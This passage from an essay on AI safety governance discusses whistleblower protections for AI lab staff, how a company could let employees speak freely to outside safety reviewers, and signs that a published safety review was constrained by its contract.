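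On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also repeats a claim from The New York Times that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. An outside reviewer who had heard that warning in the spring would have known to examine the monitoring.

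The dismissals can silence staff even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot tell which conversations are safe. Balesni made a similar point in a post that CNBC quoted, saying former colleagues worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. But OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing the rule without discussing the individuals.

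### Protecting staff who talk to reviewers

The three researchers asked OpenAI for something similar. In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they urge the company to set out clearly "how employees may work with external safety organizations". Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team are a useful model, because staff may share anything outside a few named categories.

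Larkfield could name the reviewers in its staff policy as authorised recipients of company information, apart from listed exceptions, and give staff a channel for messaging them that managers cannot read. The reviewer could choose whom to interview and speak to 25 people when she needs only five, which would make it harder to trace a remark to the person who made it. If Larkfield dismissed any of those interviewed within a year, the independent directors could examine the reasons before the dismissal took effect. Larkfield could still dismiss someone who had sold its secrets, but it would have to show the evidence to somebody outside the management chain.

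### Signs of a constrained report

Readers rarely see the contract, but its effects often show in the published text. The following signs justify asking the reviewer more questions:

- The report does not describe the terms of the work. Apollo negotiated the right to do so, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out its staff's working conditions before the work began.
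- The conclusion is broader than the tests. OpenAI itself advises evaluators to specify which claim their setup was meant to address.
- Important facts follow phrases such as "the company informed us", with no sign that the reviewer checked them.
- The reviewer does not give the number of working days, or the version of the model that she tested.
- There are redactions but no statement about whether they mattered, or a short public summary of a much longer private report.
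- The report mentions interviews without revealing who chose the interviewees or whether a manager was present.
- The company's communications staff approved the text.

None of these signs proves that a company suppressed anything. A short report may reflect a small budget. But suppose Larkfield's reviewer writes, "In the tests agreed with the company, and based on the information provided, we found no evidence that the filter is inadequate." Larkfield agreed to the tests and provided the information, and the sentence would be true even if she had tested the filter for only an afternoon. A reader should ask her which tests she proposed that Larkfield refused, and whether her contract allows her to answer.
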